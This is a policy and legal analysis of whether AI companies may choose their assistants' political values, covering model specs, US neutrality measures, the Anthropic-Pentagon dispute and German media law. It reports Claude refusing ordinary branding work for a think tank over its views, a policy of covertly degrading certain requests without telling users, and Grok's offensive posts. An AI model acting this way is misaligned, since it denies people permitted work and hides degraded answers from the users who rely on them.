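Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people across political divides and mostly keep their personal opinions to themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that their supporters would recognize. It also wants Claude to state well-established facts plainly, even if some people dislike them.

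Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to describe good character. An outsider can read a transcript to check whether an assistant followed a rule such as "don't volunteer an opinion on abortion". Good character can cover cases nobody foresaw, but a customer will find it harder to predict how the assistant will behave. OpenAI is now moving partway toward Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. But the new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

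Google has been the most cautious of the four. In 2024 it stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections worldwide. xAI has been the least cautious and has changed course most abruptly. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized edit to the system prompt and began publishing its prompts. That July it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, then deleted the instruction after Grok praised Hitler in public posts.

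### Reasons to leave the choice to companies

A provider's political rules express a view about how to talk to people who disagree, and the First Amendment probably protects them. The moral argument for leaving providers free to choose their rules doesn't depend on American law. Someone who founds a company to build a Catholic or socialist assistant has much the same claim to be left alone as the founder of a Catholic or socialist magazine.

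Companies also need room to experiment, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. When Google restricted election questions in 2024, many people thought refusal was the responsible choice. By February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* was promoting "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Anthropic loosened its own ban on campaign material after users complained. A statute passed in 2024 could have locked in that year's caution, and a legislature would have taken much longer than a company to notice the mistake.

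If companies can openly choose an assistant's values, people who dislike the mainstream assistants can build and use others. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, launched a search assistant in 2025 using technology from the AI company Perplexity, which lets customers choose the sources that answers draw on. A neutrality duty on sources could make such choices illegal if it covered every deployer. But this is mainly an argument against covering everyone, because a law limited to the largest providers' own products would leave small conservative or socialist rivals free to choose their assistants' values.

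Safety rules create a harder problem. Suppose a group that believes an election was stolen asks an assistant to compile the home addresses of election officials. The provider would want to refuse because of the danger to the officials, but the group could sue, alleging that the provider refused because of the group's politics. A provider might win every such case and still become more reluctant to refuse dangerous requests from political groups. A good statute would let it defend itself by showing that it refuses the same request from everyone, though few dangerous requests have a close match from a group with different politics.

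Finally, a company that is free to choose its own rules can refuse the government's demands, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

### Reasons to limit it

Letting providers choose their models' values freely can leave deployers with less freedom. Most political groups can't afford to train a leading model, so a new assistant with its own viewpoint usually depends on another company's model. OpenAI has said it expects AI to become "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and gives this as a reason to impose few fixed rules on its customers. A supporter of an access duty could quote the same words to argue that the law should treat OpenAI as an infrastructure company.

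A deployer can depend less on AI developers by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The model's developer can't then withdraw it or change its behaviour. But the deployer has to pay for the computers and staff, and gives up whatever advantage the best closed models have.

A second reason to limit companies' freedom is that they can hide their choices from users. A June 2026 case shows how, although it had nothing to do with party politics. Willison (2026) describes an outcry over a policy in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models, which were to identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company agreed to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national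 security concerns.

A provider could use the same method on a campaign group's leaflet about voter ID. The group would get a dull draft and couldn't tell whether it was sabotage or an ordinary bad answer. In Anthropic's case, the public could object because the company had disclosed the policy, though not prominently, and the objections worked. This supports the case for public pressure, but public pressure can't correct a policy that a company keeps entirely secret.

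Deployers can also hide which model an assistant runs on. In one OpenAI example, a deployer tells the model to call itself Fred and to deflect questions about whether it is based on GPT-4. OpenAI says the model should comply, but adds that misleading people with the model's output may violate its usage policies. A voter who talks to Fred about taxes can't look up how the underlying model scored for political bias without knowing which model it is.

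### Claude and the Heartland Institute

Conservatives have cited one refusal as proof that AI companies deny service to people they disagree with. Donald Kendal described the refusal in a June 2026 article for TheBlaze, a conservative news site. He directs a centre at the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change.

A colleague of Kendal's had been using Claude to help design climate-conferences.com, a website for the institute. When the colleague asked for ideas to make Heartland's brand more prominent on the site, Claude refused. In the reply Kendal quotes, Claude objected that its help would make "climate misinformation more polished and persuasive", and said this applied "even as a design task". It offered to help if it had misunderstood the site's purpose.

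Kendal's evidence comes second-hand from the colleague who had the conversation. The article quotes the refusal but not the rest of the exchange, and it doesn't identify the version of Claude or mention a second attempt. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Nothing in the account is implausible, but a model's output is partly random, so the same request might have succeeded a minute later. One refusal is enough to show that Claude can behave this way, but not to estimate how often it does.

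A paired test would provide stronger evidence. Someone could ask for the same branding ideas on behalf of Heartland and an environmental group that runs conferences, 50 times for each. If Claude refused Heartland 40 times and never refused the environmental group, the favouritism would be obvious. If it refused Heartland only once, the incident would look more like an error.

Kendal presents the incident as a denial of access, but Anthropic didn't close the institute's account, and Claude had already been working on the site. By that standard, Claude refused to produce certain content, but Anthropic didn't deny the institute service.

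The reason Claude gave makes the case less clear. When an assistant refuses content, it normally objects to what it would have to write. For example, it might decline to write an article claiming that carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet, whoever asked for it. But suggesting a bigger logo involves no claim about the climate. Claude objected to the organisation and to what its site would be used for, so although it refused content, it did so for the kind of reason that an access duty is supposed to rule out.

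Whether the refusal would be illegal depends on what duty the law imposed. An access duty limited to accounts, prices and speed would not cover it. A duty that extended to individual requests probably would, unless Anthropic could persuade a judge that it was acting against misinformation and not against an opinion. That defence would be reasonable for an article on climate science but is hard to accept for a logo. Under a disclosure duty, Heartland would have had little to complain about, because Claude openly refused and explained why. The designer would have been worse off if Claude had offered deliberately weak ideas without explanation.

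Kendal compares AI companies to a power company that decides which newspapers may plug into the grid. The comparison fits Heartland's account better than it fits the branding ideas, which Claude would have had to come up with itself.

The remedies Kendal wants include "open access for lawful users". This is close to a duty to serve everyone, though Kendal would still let companies refuse to help with fraud, violence and other clear harms.

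### A party's campaign assistant

Suppose a political party pays for access to a large provider's model to run a chatbot on its website. In the system prompt, the party instructs the model to explain its platform, argue for voter ID and answer critics. Whether this is legal would depend on which duties the law imposed, and on whom.

| Rule | Effect on the party's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Access duty against political discrimination | The provider must offer the party the same terms as its rivals, but could ban campaign chatbots for everyone |
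| Duty to serve all comers | The provider must accept the party unless it has a good reason not to |
| Answer duty on the provider only | The chatbot is legal, but the provider's own assistant must be even-handed |
| Answer duty on deployers too | The chatbot is illegal, because it argues for one side |
| Source duty on deployers too | The chatbot couldn't leave out newspapers or institutes because of their politics |
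| Disclosure duty | The chatbot is legal if it tells users whose side it is on |

A legislature that passed the first and fourth rules together would give the party a right to buy the model and then forbid it to use the model for campaigning. Legislators could do this by accident. They might write "any AI system that answers political questions must be neutral" with ChatGPT in mind and ban every campaign chatbot in the country.

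The simplest solution is to exempt products that openly take a side. Users of a party's website expect to hear the party's case, just as they do from its leaflets. But a dominant provider could use the same exemption to escape its duty by putting a small label on its main assistant. The law could prevent this by offering the exemption only to deployers that build on somebody else's model. It would also need to address partisan products disguised as neutral ones, such as a chatbot called Neutral Voter Guide that is run by a party committee. A disclosure duty would solve most of that problem, because the harm comes from the disguise and not from the argument.

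Under OpenAI's current Model Spec, which governs how its models behave, a chatbot should play the partisan role that a political party gives it. But OpenAI's usage policies, which govern what customers may do with the models, ban mass campaigning, and this would probably stop the party from launching the chatbot at all. Anthropic's narrower ban might allow an honest party chatbot.

An access duty would also have to cover what happens after the party signs up. Suppose that two weeks before the election, the provider adds a filter against false claims to every party's chatbot, and it blocks, say, 8% of one party's replies and 2% of its rival's. Either the first party's chatbot makes more false claims, or the filter is slanted against that party. The percentages wouldn't show which, so a regulator would have to read the blocked replies and judge whether they were false, days before people voted.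 A requirement to give notice of such changes, or to avoid them just before an election except in an emergency, would be easier to enforce than a rule about the filter's accuracy.

### Meta's settlement with Robby Starbuck

Outside pressure has already affected how companies choose an assistant's values. Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its assistant had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

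The lawsuit concerned false statements about one man, which defamation law already covers. The settlement went further by giving Starbuck a say in how Meta's models treat politics in general. It is unclear how much he has changed them. Before the lawsuit, Meta had already announced that it was trying to reduce a left lean in its models, and that its new Llama 4 models refused less than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7%.

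Both supporters and opponents of a neutrality duty can cite this case. A company is entitled to take advice from anyone, and if its models lean left, a conservative critic may be a sensible choice. But the public had no part in the arrangement and can't see what advice Starbuck gives, and progressive groups have no equivalent right to be consulted. A private settlement favors whoever has the strongest lawsuit, while a published legal standard would at least apply to everyone.

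### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a provider can keep its own limits when the government objects, though the dispute was not about even-handed answers.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days. The ban also covers contractors' use of Claude in Defense Department work.

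The government had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results so far. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In August the same court found that designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal.

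On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

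On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

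The Pentagon's demand resembles a duty to serve everyone. An access duty that banned only political discrimination would have allowed Anthropic's two limits, because they concerned uses, not anyone's opinions. Under a duty to accept every lawful use, Anthropic would have had to convince a regulator that its limits were reasonable. Kendal's standard of open access for lawful users could have the same effect, although the article is about a think tank's website, not weapons.

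Katsas's reasoning also applies to ordinary deployers. The Pentagon worried that the maker of a model it relied on could quietly change how the model behaved. A political party with a campaign chatbot or a newspaper with a news assistant has the same worry. The Pentagon could respond by punishing the provider, while the party and the newspaper can only switch to another model or ask a legislature for help.

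Companies can lose this freedom even if no neutrality law passes. The Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without one, and federal purchasing rules now also cover assistants' political answers. A published statute that provided for notice and an appeal would be easier to challenge than an ultimatum with a three-day deadline. But the government could still issue such ultimatums, and an administration that wanted to punish a provider would have one more law to use.

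## What have US officials demanded so far?

US officials have pressed for politically neutral AI in letters, purchasing rules, a proposed enforcement policy and draft laws. Only the purchasing rules are binding so far, and they apply only to what companies sell to the federal government.

| Measure | Legal force | Closest duty |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri's letters, July 2025 | A threat to investigate | Answer duty |
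| "Woke AI" order, July 2025, and budget office memo, December 2025 | Binding on federal agencies, and on vendors through their contracts | Answer duty, with a disclosure exception |
| Draft federal contract clause, March and June 2026 | Still a draft in August 2026 | Answer duty |
| Federal Trade Commission proposal, July 2026 | None yet, and little of its own if adopted | Disclosure duty |
| Texas's HB 149 as introduced, 2025 | None, because legislators removed the provision | Access duty, perhaps also source duty |
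| Senator Blackburn's draft bill, 2026 | None | Depends on what the auditors measure |

### Letters from officials

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta to object that chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He asked for internal documents about how the companies shape their chatbots' answers and suggested that the rankings might break Missouri's law against deceiving consumers. Microsoft got a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

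Bailey was in effect demanding an answer duty, with himself as the judge of which answers were fair. His legal threat was weak, because how five presidents compare on antisemitism is largely a matter of opinion, and the court in *Search King* had held that even a numerical ranking of websites is an opinion that nobody can prove false. But a company that gets such a letter has to pay lawyers and search its files, and it may decide that one answer about presidents isn't worth the trouble. This kind of informal pressure, which lawyers call jawboning, can change a product before any judge has looked at the demand.

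Members of Congress have also used letters. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for records of their dealings with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pushed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. That October Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her, and called this part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Google soon removed Gemma from a website where people could try it, saying it had built the model for developers, not to answer the public's factual questions. Blackburn had good grounds for complaint even without the claim of bias, because a made-up accusation can be defamatory whatever the victim's party.

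Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued in his 2025 letter to Google's chief executive that officials shouldn't use their power to change chatbots' answers. Jordan's inquiry started from much the same principle, applied to the other party's officials.

### Conditions on federal purchases

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the language models that federal agencies buy and sets two conditions, which the administration calls the Unbiased AI Principles. The first is truth-seeking, meaning that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, meaning that a model should be nonpartisan and not slant its responses toward "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments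 into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

With that exception, the order combines an answer duty with a disclosure duty. A federal speechwriter could still ask for a one-sided argument for voter ID, and a vendor could keep a deliberate slant if users could easily see it. The order's examples are less even-handed than its general wording. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out that the administration lists the ideas it objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model tuned to favour tax cuts would also break the rule, but vendors can tell from the list which complaints to expect.

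In December, White House budget director Vought (2025) issued instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Companies seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. They must also provide basic documents, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give federal users a way to report bad answers. Under the July order, a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

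Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists several exemptions, including models under free, open-source licences and models that a contractor uses only incidentally for its own administration.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a serious gap because a model's score depends heavily on the prompts and the grader. A vendor can accurately report the result of the test on which its model does best and still tell the agency very little.

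The next step would be to write the principles into a standard contract clause. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs many of the contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. It published a first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March and gave companies two weeks to comment. After they complained, it extended the deadline to 3 April and dropped the clause from its planned contract update.

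A revised draft followed in June. The law firm Jenner & Block found that the section on unbiased AI was the only part that had become stricter. The new draft also divides companies into four roles, from the model's developer to the business that provides a service with it, each with its own obligations. The government's direct contractor still has to make sure that the others comply. So a company selling an agency a document-search tool built on Claude might have to answer for Anthropic's compliance, although Jenner & Block note that a model's provider may have no contract with the government and may not know that it is supporting a government contract. GSA was still taking comments on 3 August, as shown by *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal vendors.

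None of this is common carriage. A carrier must serve any member of the public who asks, whereas a vendor accepts the neutrality terms as part of a sale to the government and can avoid them by not selling. The order doesn't require OpenAI to accept a campaign group as a customer, and it doesn't regulate what ChatGPT tells a voter at home. The government also has a much stronger legal position when it is the buyer. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which oppose the administration's other plans, concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

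Purchasing rules could still indirectly change the assistants the public uses. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that companies generally can't build a separate version of a model for each state, so the strictest large state can set the national standard. A very large federal customer might have a similar effect if a provider retrained its main model to win the contract. But if a system prompt is enough to satisfy the agency, the provider can add one to the agency's assistant without changing everyone else's.

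### Undisclosed steering as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wants its policy to cover the assistants that the public uses. On 1 July 2026 its two commissioners, both Republicans, approved the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to produce such a statement.

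The FTC enforces a law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, that bans deceptive business practices. Since 1984 it has used the same test, as PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The FTC applies the test to AI in four steps:

1. AI companies tell the public that their assistants aim for accuracy. The FTC cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
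2. Consumers believe them. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.
3. Users therefore reasonably expect the most accurate answer the system can manage, unless the company has told them otherwise.
4. A company that deliberately steers answers toward some other goal, and doesn't tell users, misleads them.

The company's motive makes no difference. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC's examples of motives include a developer's policy preferences, public pressure over sensitive answers, and the demands of state law. One example is a company that trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The theory doesn't cover honest mistakes, so a provider is not in breach if its model invents a statistic.

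Suppose a provider secretly trained its assistant to leave out the number of citizens who lack identification when asked about voter ID. The FTC would call that deception. It would have no case if the omission came from an imbalance in the training text, even though voters would read the same answer. The proposal would therefore do nothing about an unintended lean. To prove a deliberate one, the FTC would need the company's internal records, which it has the power to demand.

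The second step is the weakest. The FTC took the 90% figure from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research rather than from the research itself. The figure also measures how often people check an answer, and people may skip checking because they are busy or the question was trivial, not because they trust the company to have no political aims.

The third step is convincing for facts but not for questions of value. There is no most accurate answer to whether a state should require voter ID. OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT should set out several sides instead of choosing one serves a goal other than accuracy, and so does training an assistant to be polite. PPC Land notes that the FTC doesn't define the line between routine safety training and prohibited steering.

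#### The way out through disclosure

A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts other objectives ahead of what they would expect. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026), an advertising law firm, calls this standard fairly demanding. The FTC would not accept a sentence buried in the terms of service, and it doubts that a single notice would be enough if the company later moved it to the fine print. The notice must be more visible and persistent the further an assistant departs from what people expect.

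This makes the proposal a limited disclosure duty. OpenAI could make ChatGPT conservative or progressive if it told users prominently enough. But publishing the rules on a separate web page, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, might not be enough for a rule that would surprise users, because most users will never open that page.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz compares the idea to earlier proposals for social media, under which platforms could set any moderation rules they liked as long as they published them and applied them consistently.

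#### The claim to override Colorado's law

Much of the FTC's statement is about Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has little to do with political answers. The law is meant to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The FTC objects that it pushes companies to avoid disparate impact, meaning unequal results for groups such as races or sexes, even if nobody intended them. The FTC argues that a company might have to replace a correct result with one that makes outcomes more equal across groups, and that if it did so without telling its customers, Colorado would have forced it to deceive them.

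The FTC concludes that federal law overrides the state's. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the FTC's reasoning that a state law requiring a company to deceive consumers "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban on deception. The FTC Act has no provision expressly overriding state laws like this one, so the FTC has to rely on an implied conflict. PPC Land explains that a court would have to find that a company can't obey both laws at once.

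The option of disclosure undermines this argument. Steptoe says a company could comply with both laws by adjusting its results to satisfy Colorado and prominently telling users that it had done so. If that works, the laws don't conflict, but no court has ruled on the question.

xAI sued over the original version of Colorado's law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On 27 April a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce that law or any amended version until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had decided the constitutional challenge. In May the legislature replaced the law with one that focuses on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to PPC Land, the FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" the law, but thinks the new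 version raises many of the same concerns.

#### Objections to the FTC's proposal

Hardly anyone disputes that ordinary deception law covers AI. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that earlier FTC cases were mostly about what a product could do, such as the case against DoNotPay, which sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer". In a comment on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI is not exempt from Section 5 and cites cases like these. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a national-security think tank, goes further and treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, though it finds the proposal incomplete.

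Critics object to the FTC moving from what a company claims about its product to how the product discusses politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that a language model has no neutral default for a company to depart from, because developers have to choose which answers to reward and every choice involves a judgment. They write that a model as a whole, like a search engine's ranking, can't be accurate in the way an individual fact can. *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), from the technology law firm ZwillGen, makes the same criticism.

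The three groups also ask readers to imagine the policy applied to newspapers. Papers advertise that they report the truth, and readers rely on that claim. By the FTC's reasoning, the agency could order a paper it considered ideological to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer, which almost everyone would call censorship.

The groups add that the FTC warns about developers who want to correct historical injustices or promote "so-called 'equity'", but gives no example of a company steering its AI to the right. A later commission could use the same theory against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety, and the groups promise to oppose that too. They also see a contradiction in the administration's position, because in March 2026 the White House proposed that Americans should be able to seek redress when federal agencies dictate what AI platforms tell them.

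Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026) criticizes the proposal from the left. The group, which campaigns on media policy, calls it part of a "war on diversity, equity and inclusion" and thinks officials should instead open AI systems to independent researchers looking for discrimination against protected groups. In its full filing, Free Press (2026) also argues that the FTC would have to show in each case that a misleading claim was material. That could be hard, because a customer who pays for ChatGPT to write code might not have cared or cancelled if they had learned how it handles abortion.

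The R Street Institute agrees with the FTC that states are passing too many AI laws, and counts more than 1,800 AI-related measures pending around the country. But it wants Congress to address this, and says that Section 5 is "not a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing". R Street and Free Press are rarely on the same side, but both raise the free-speech objection, so it is harder to dismiss as partisan.

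These objections are much weaker when a company has made a specific promise. OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. If it secretly did so, the FTC could compare the hidden instruction with the promise without having to decide what an objective answer on voter ID would be. The word "accurate" in an advertisement is a far vaguer promise, and under the FTC's theory it would cover almost everything an assistant writes.

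#### Has the FTC adopted it?

Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and no final version appears to have been published since. Adopting the statement would not change the law, and the FTC would still have to bring a case and persuade a judge before it could punish ideological steering. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, ranks policy statements as the FTC's least binding tool, and proposed ones as weaker still. It also notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerned a company that exaggerated how well its AI could replace customer service staff.

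The FTC might not need to act, because a provider that wants to avoid an investigation can adjust its model to fit the agency's examples. This is the jawboning that the three groups fear. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz adds that presidents can now remove FTC commissioners at will, after a Supreme Court decision, so the agency's priorities are likely to follow the president's more closely.

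### Texas's abandoned ban

Texas came closest to a statute against political discrimination by AI. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149), sponsored by Capriglione, defined political viewpoint discrimination as the "intentional limitation of a person's ability to express or receive" another person's expression, based solely on political beliefs, opinions or affiliation. As introduced, the bill prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally caused such discrimination.

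This was mainly an access duty. A provider that cut off a group for supporting voter ID would have limited the group's ability to express itself. The word "receive" might have added a source duty, because an assistant that hid a policy institute's reports because of their politics would keep readers from seeing them. A slanted answer in the assistant's own words would probably have been legal, since it stops nobody from speaking or reading anyone else. The words "intentional" and "solely" would also have helped providers. In the Heartland Institute's dispute with Claude, for instance, Anthropic could have argued that the refusal was at least partly about misinformation.

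A second part of the provision would have barred online services from using AI to ban, demote, demonetize or "debank" users over political speech, or to censor users' posts by altering them. It made exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and intellectual property infringement.

Summaries of the Act disagree about whether it contains this ban. In the enrolled text of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, the version that both chambers passed, the chapters with the definitions and prohibitions contain neither the definition nor the ban. The closest remaining provision forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights. That does little for a customer whom OpenAI turns away, because the First Amendment doesn't bind OpenAI and, under the Act, the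 provision doesn't create or expand any right. A separate section forbids intentional discrimination against protected classes, but political opinion isn't among its examples, which include race, sex and religion.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. Closing one account over politics could have been expensive under the original ban, but it is unlikely to cost a company anything under the Act as it stands.

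### Congress after the November elections

Senator Blackburn released a draft of a broad federal AI law in March 2026. It would require companies to have high-risk AI systems audited every year for bias, including discrimination based on politics. These audits could support almost any of the duties, depending on what the auditors checked. Comparing how a company treats customers of different parties would enforce an access duty, while grading the assistant's replies would enforce an answer duty.

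The draft's prospects are poor. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms and take control that month, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale. They have little reason to revive a measure that grew out of complaints about bias against conservatives. At hearings, they can question officials about the purchasing rules and the FTC's proposal. But a law to block either would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

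For the next two years, the demands most likely to affect AI companies are those that never went through Congress. They are also the easiest to undo, since a new president could revoke the "woke AI" order in a day and a new FTC majority could drop the deception theory.

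## How do other countries regulate political content in information services?

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the country's sixteen states in force since November 2020, bars large search engines and similar services from discriminating against journalism, including on political grounds. Britain requires something close to political neutrality in content itself, but only from broadcasters. The EU requires the largest online services to assess how they could harm elections, and China tells AI providers which political values their models must uphold.

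### Germany's protection for journalism

The treaty applies to media intermediaries, which are services that collect, select and present other people's journalism to the public. Search engines and social networks usually qualify. The treaty exempts services that average fewer than one million monthly users in Germany over six months, so regulators don't have to prove that a company dominates a market, only that it has an especially strong influence on whether people see the outlet in question.

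The rule itself, MStV's *§ 94 Diskriminierungsfreiheit*, recognizes two kinds of discrimination:

- The intermediary systematically departs, without good reason, from the selection criteria that the treaty makes it publish, and this helps or harms a particular outlet.
- The published criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hold outlets back.

If Google published its criteria for ranking news and then quietly ranked a conservative newspaper lower than those criteria would put it, that would be discrimination of the first kind. If Google openly announced that it ranks conservative newspapers lower, it would be following its own criteria, but that would probably still be discrimination of the second kind. Disclosure is therefore not a defence, whereas it would be under the US Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy.

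In *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for the German media regulators, Oster and Busch (2026) give the example of an intermediary that commits a violation by deliberately over- or under-representing certain journalism because of its political orientation. A single strange ranking would not be a violation. A candidate or campaign group that dislikes its search results has no claim. Normally only the affected outlet can complain, though regulators can act on their own in obvious cases.

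The fourteen regional media authorities decide such cases through a joint commission, the ZAK. The ZAK's *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021) announced the first six decisions, all involving Google. Two concerned Google's deal with the federal health ministry to give the ministry's health website a privileged position in its results, which ran from November 2020 to February 2021. The ZAK found that this unfairly held back other publishers of health journalism, including a pharmacy magazine that had complained. It didn't have to ban the deal, because a competition ruling had already ended it. The other four decisions concerned complaints from regional newspapers that were not part of Google News Showcase, which displays participating publishers' articles. The ZAK rejected these complaints because the newspapers had never tried to join and because Showcase was probably not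 an intermediary.

These cases show that a regulator can enforce a source duty without first defining political neutrality. But none was about an outlet's political views, and the health deal was easy to prove because Google had displayed the ministry's content openly. A hidden political penalty would be much harder to find. North Rhine-Westphalia's media regulator, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, asked in its *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2024) for a power to investigate and a rule requiring intermediaries to help establish the facts, arguing that it needed both to enforce the ban on discrimination.

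### German law and AI answers

In July 2026 the ZAK applied the treaty to AI search for the first time. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, it found that Google had broken both the transparency rules and the ban on discrimination. The ZAK objected that Google was favouring its own content by placing AI summaries above the ordinary results, which pushes down links to journalism. Its findings against Perplexity, an AI search company, were milder. Perplexity had no legal representative in Germany and had not published the required information. The decisions took effect immediately, and both companies had a month to appeal.

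The ZAK protected journalism as a whole against a summary that might replace it. It did not find that Google favoured left-wing or right-wing newspapers. Its decision is closer to the American cable rule in *Turner* than to a demand for political balance.

German regulators treat an AI search service's answer as the provider's own content, but they treat the provider as an intermediary for other people's content when it supplies links. Oster and Busch broadly agree, but they distinguish between two kinds of link. They think a list of links for further reading falls under the ban on discrimination, while a link supporting a particular sentence is part of the provider's own content, like a footnote in an essay. On that view, an assistant that cited only left-leaning newspapers to support its sentences might be legal, but one that listed only those newspapers for further reading would not be.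 The ZAK appears to apply the ban to both kinds of link.

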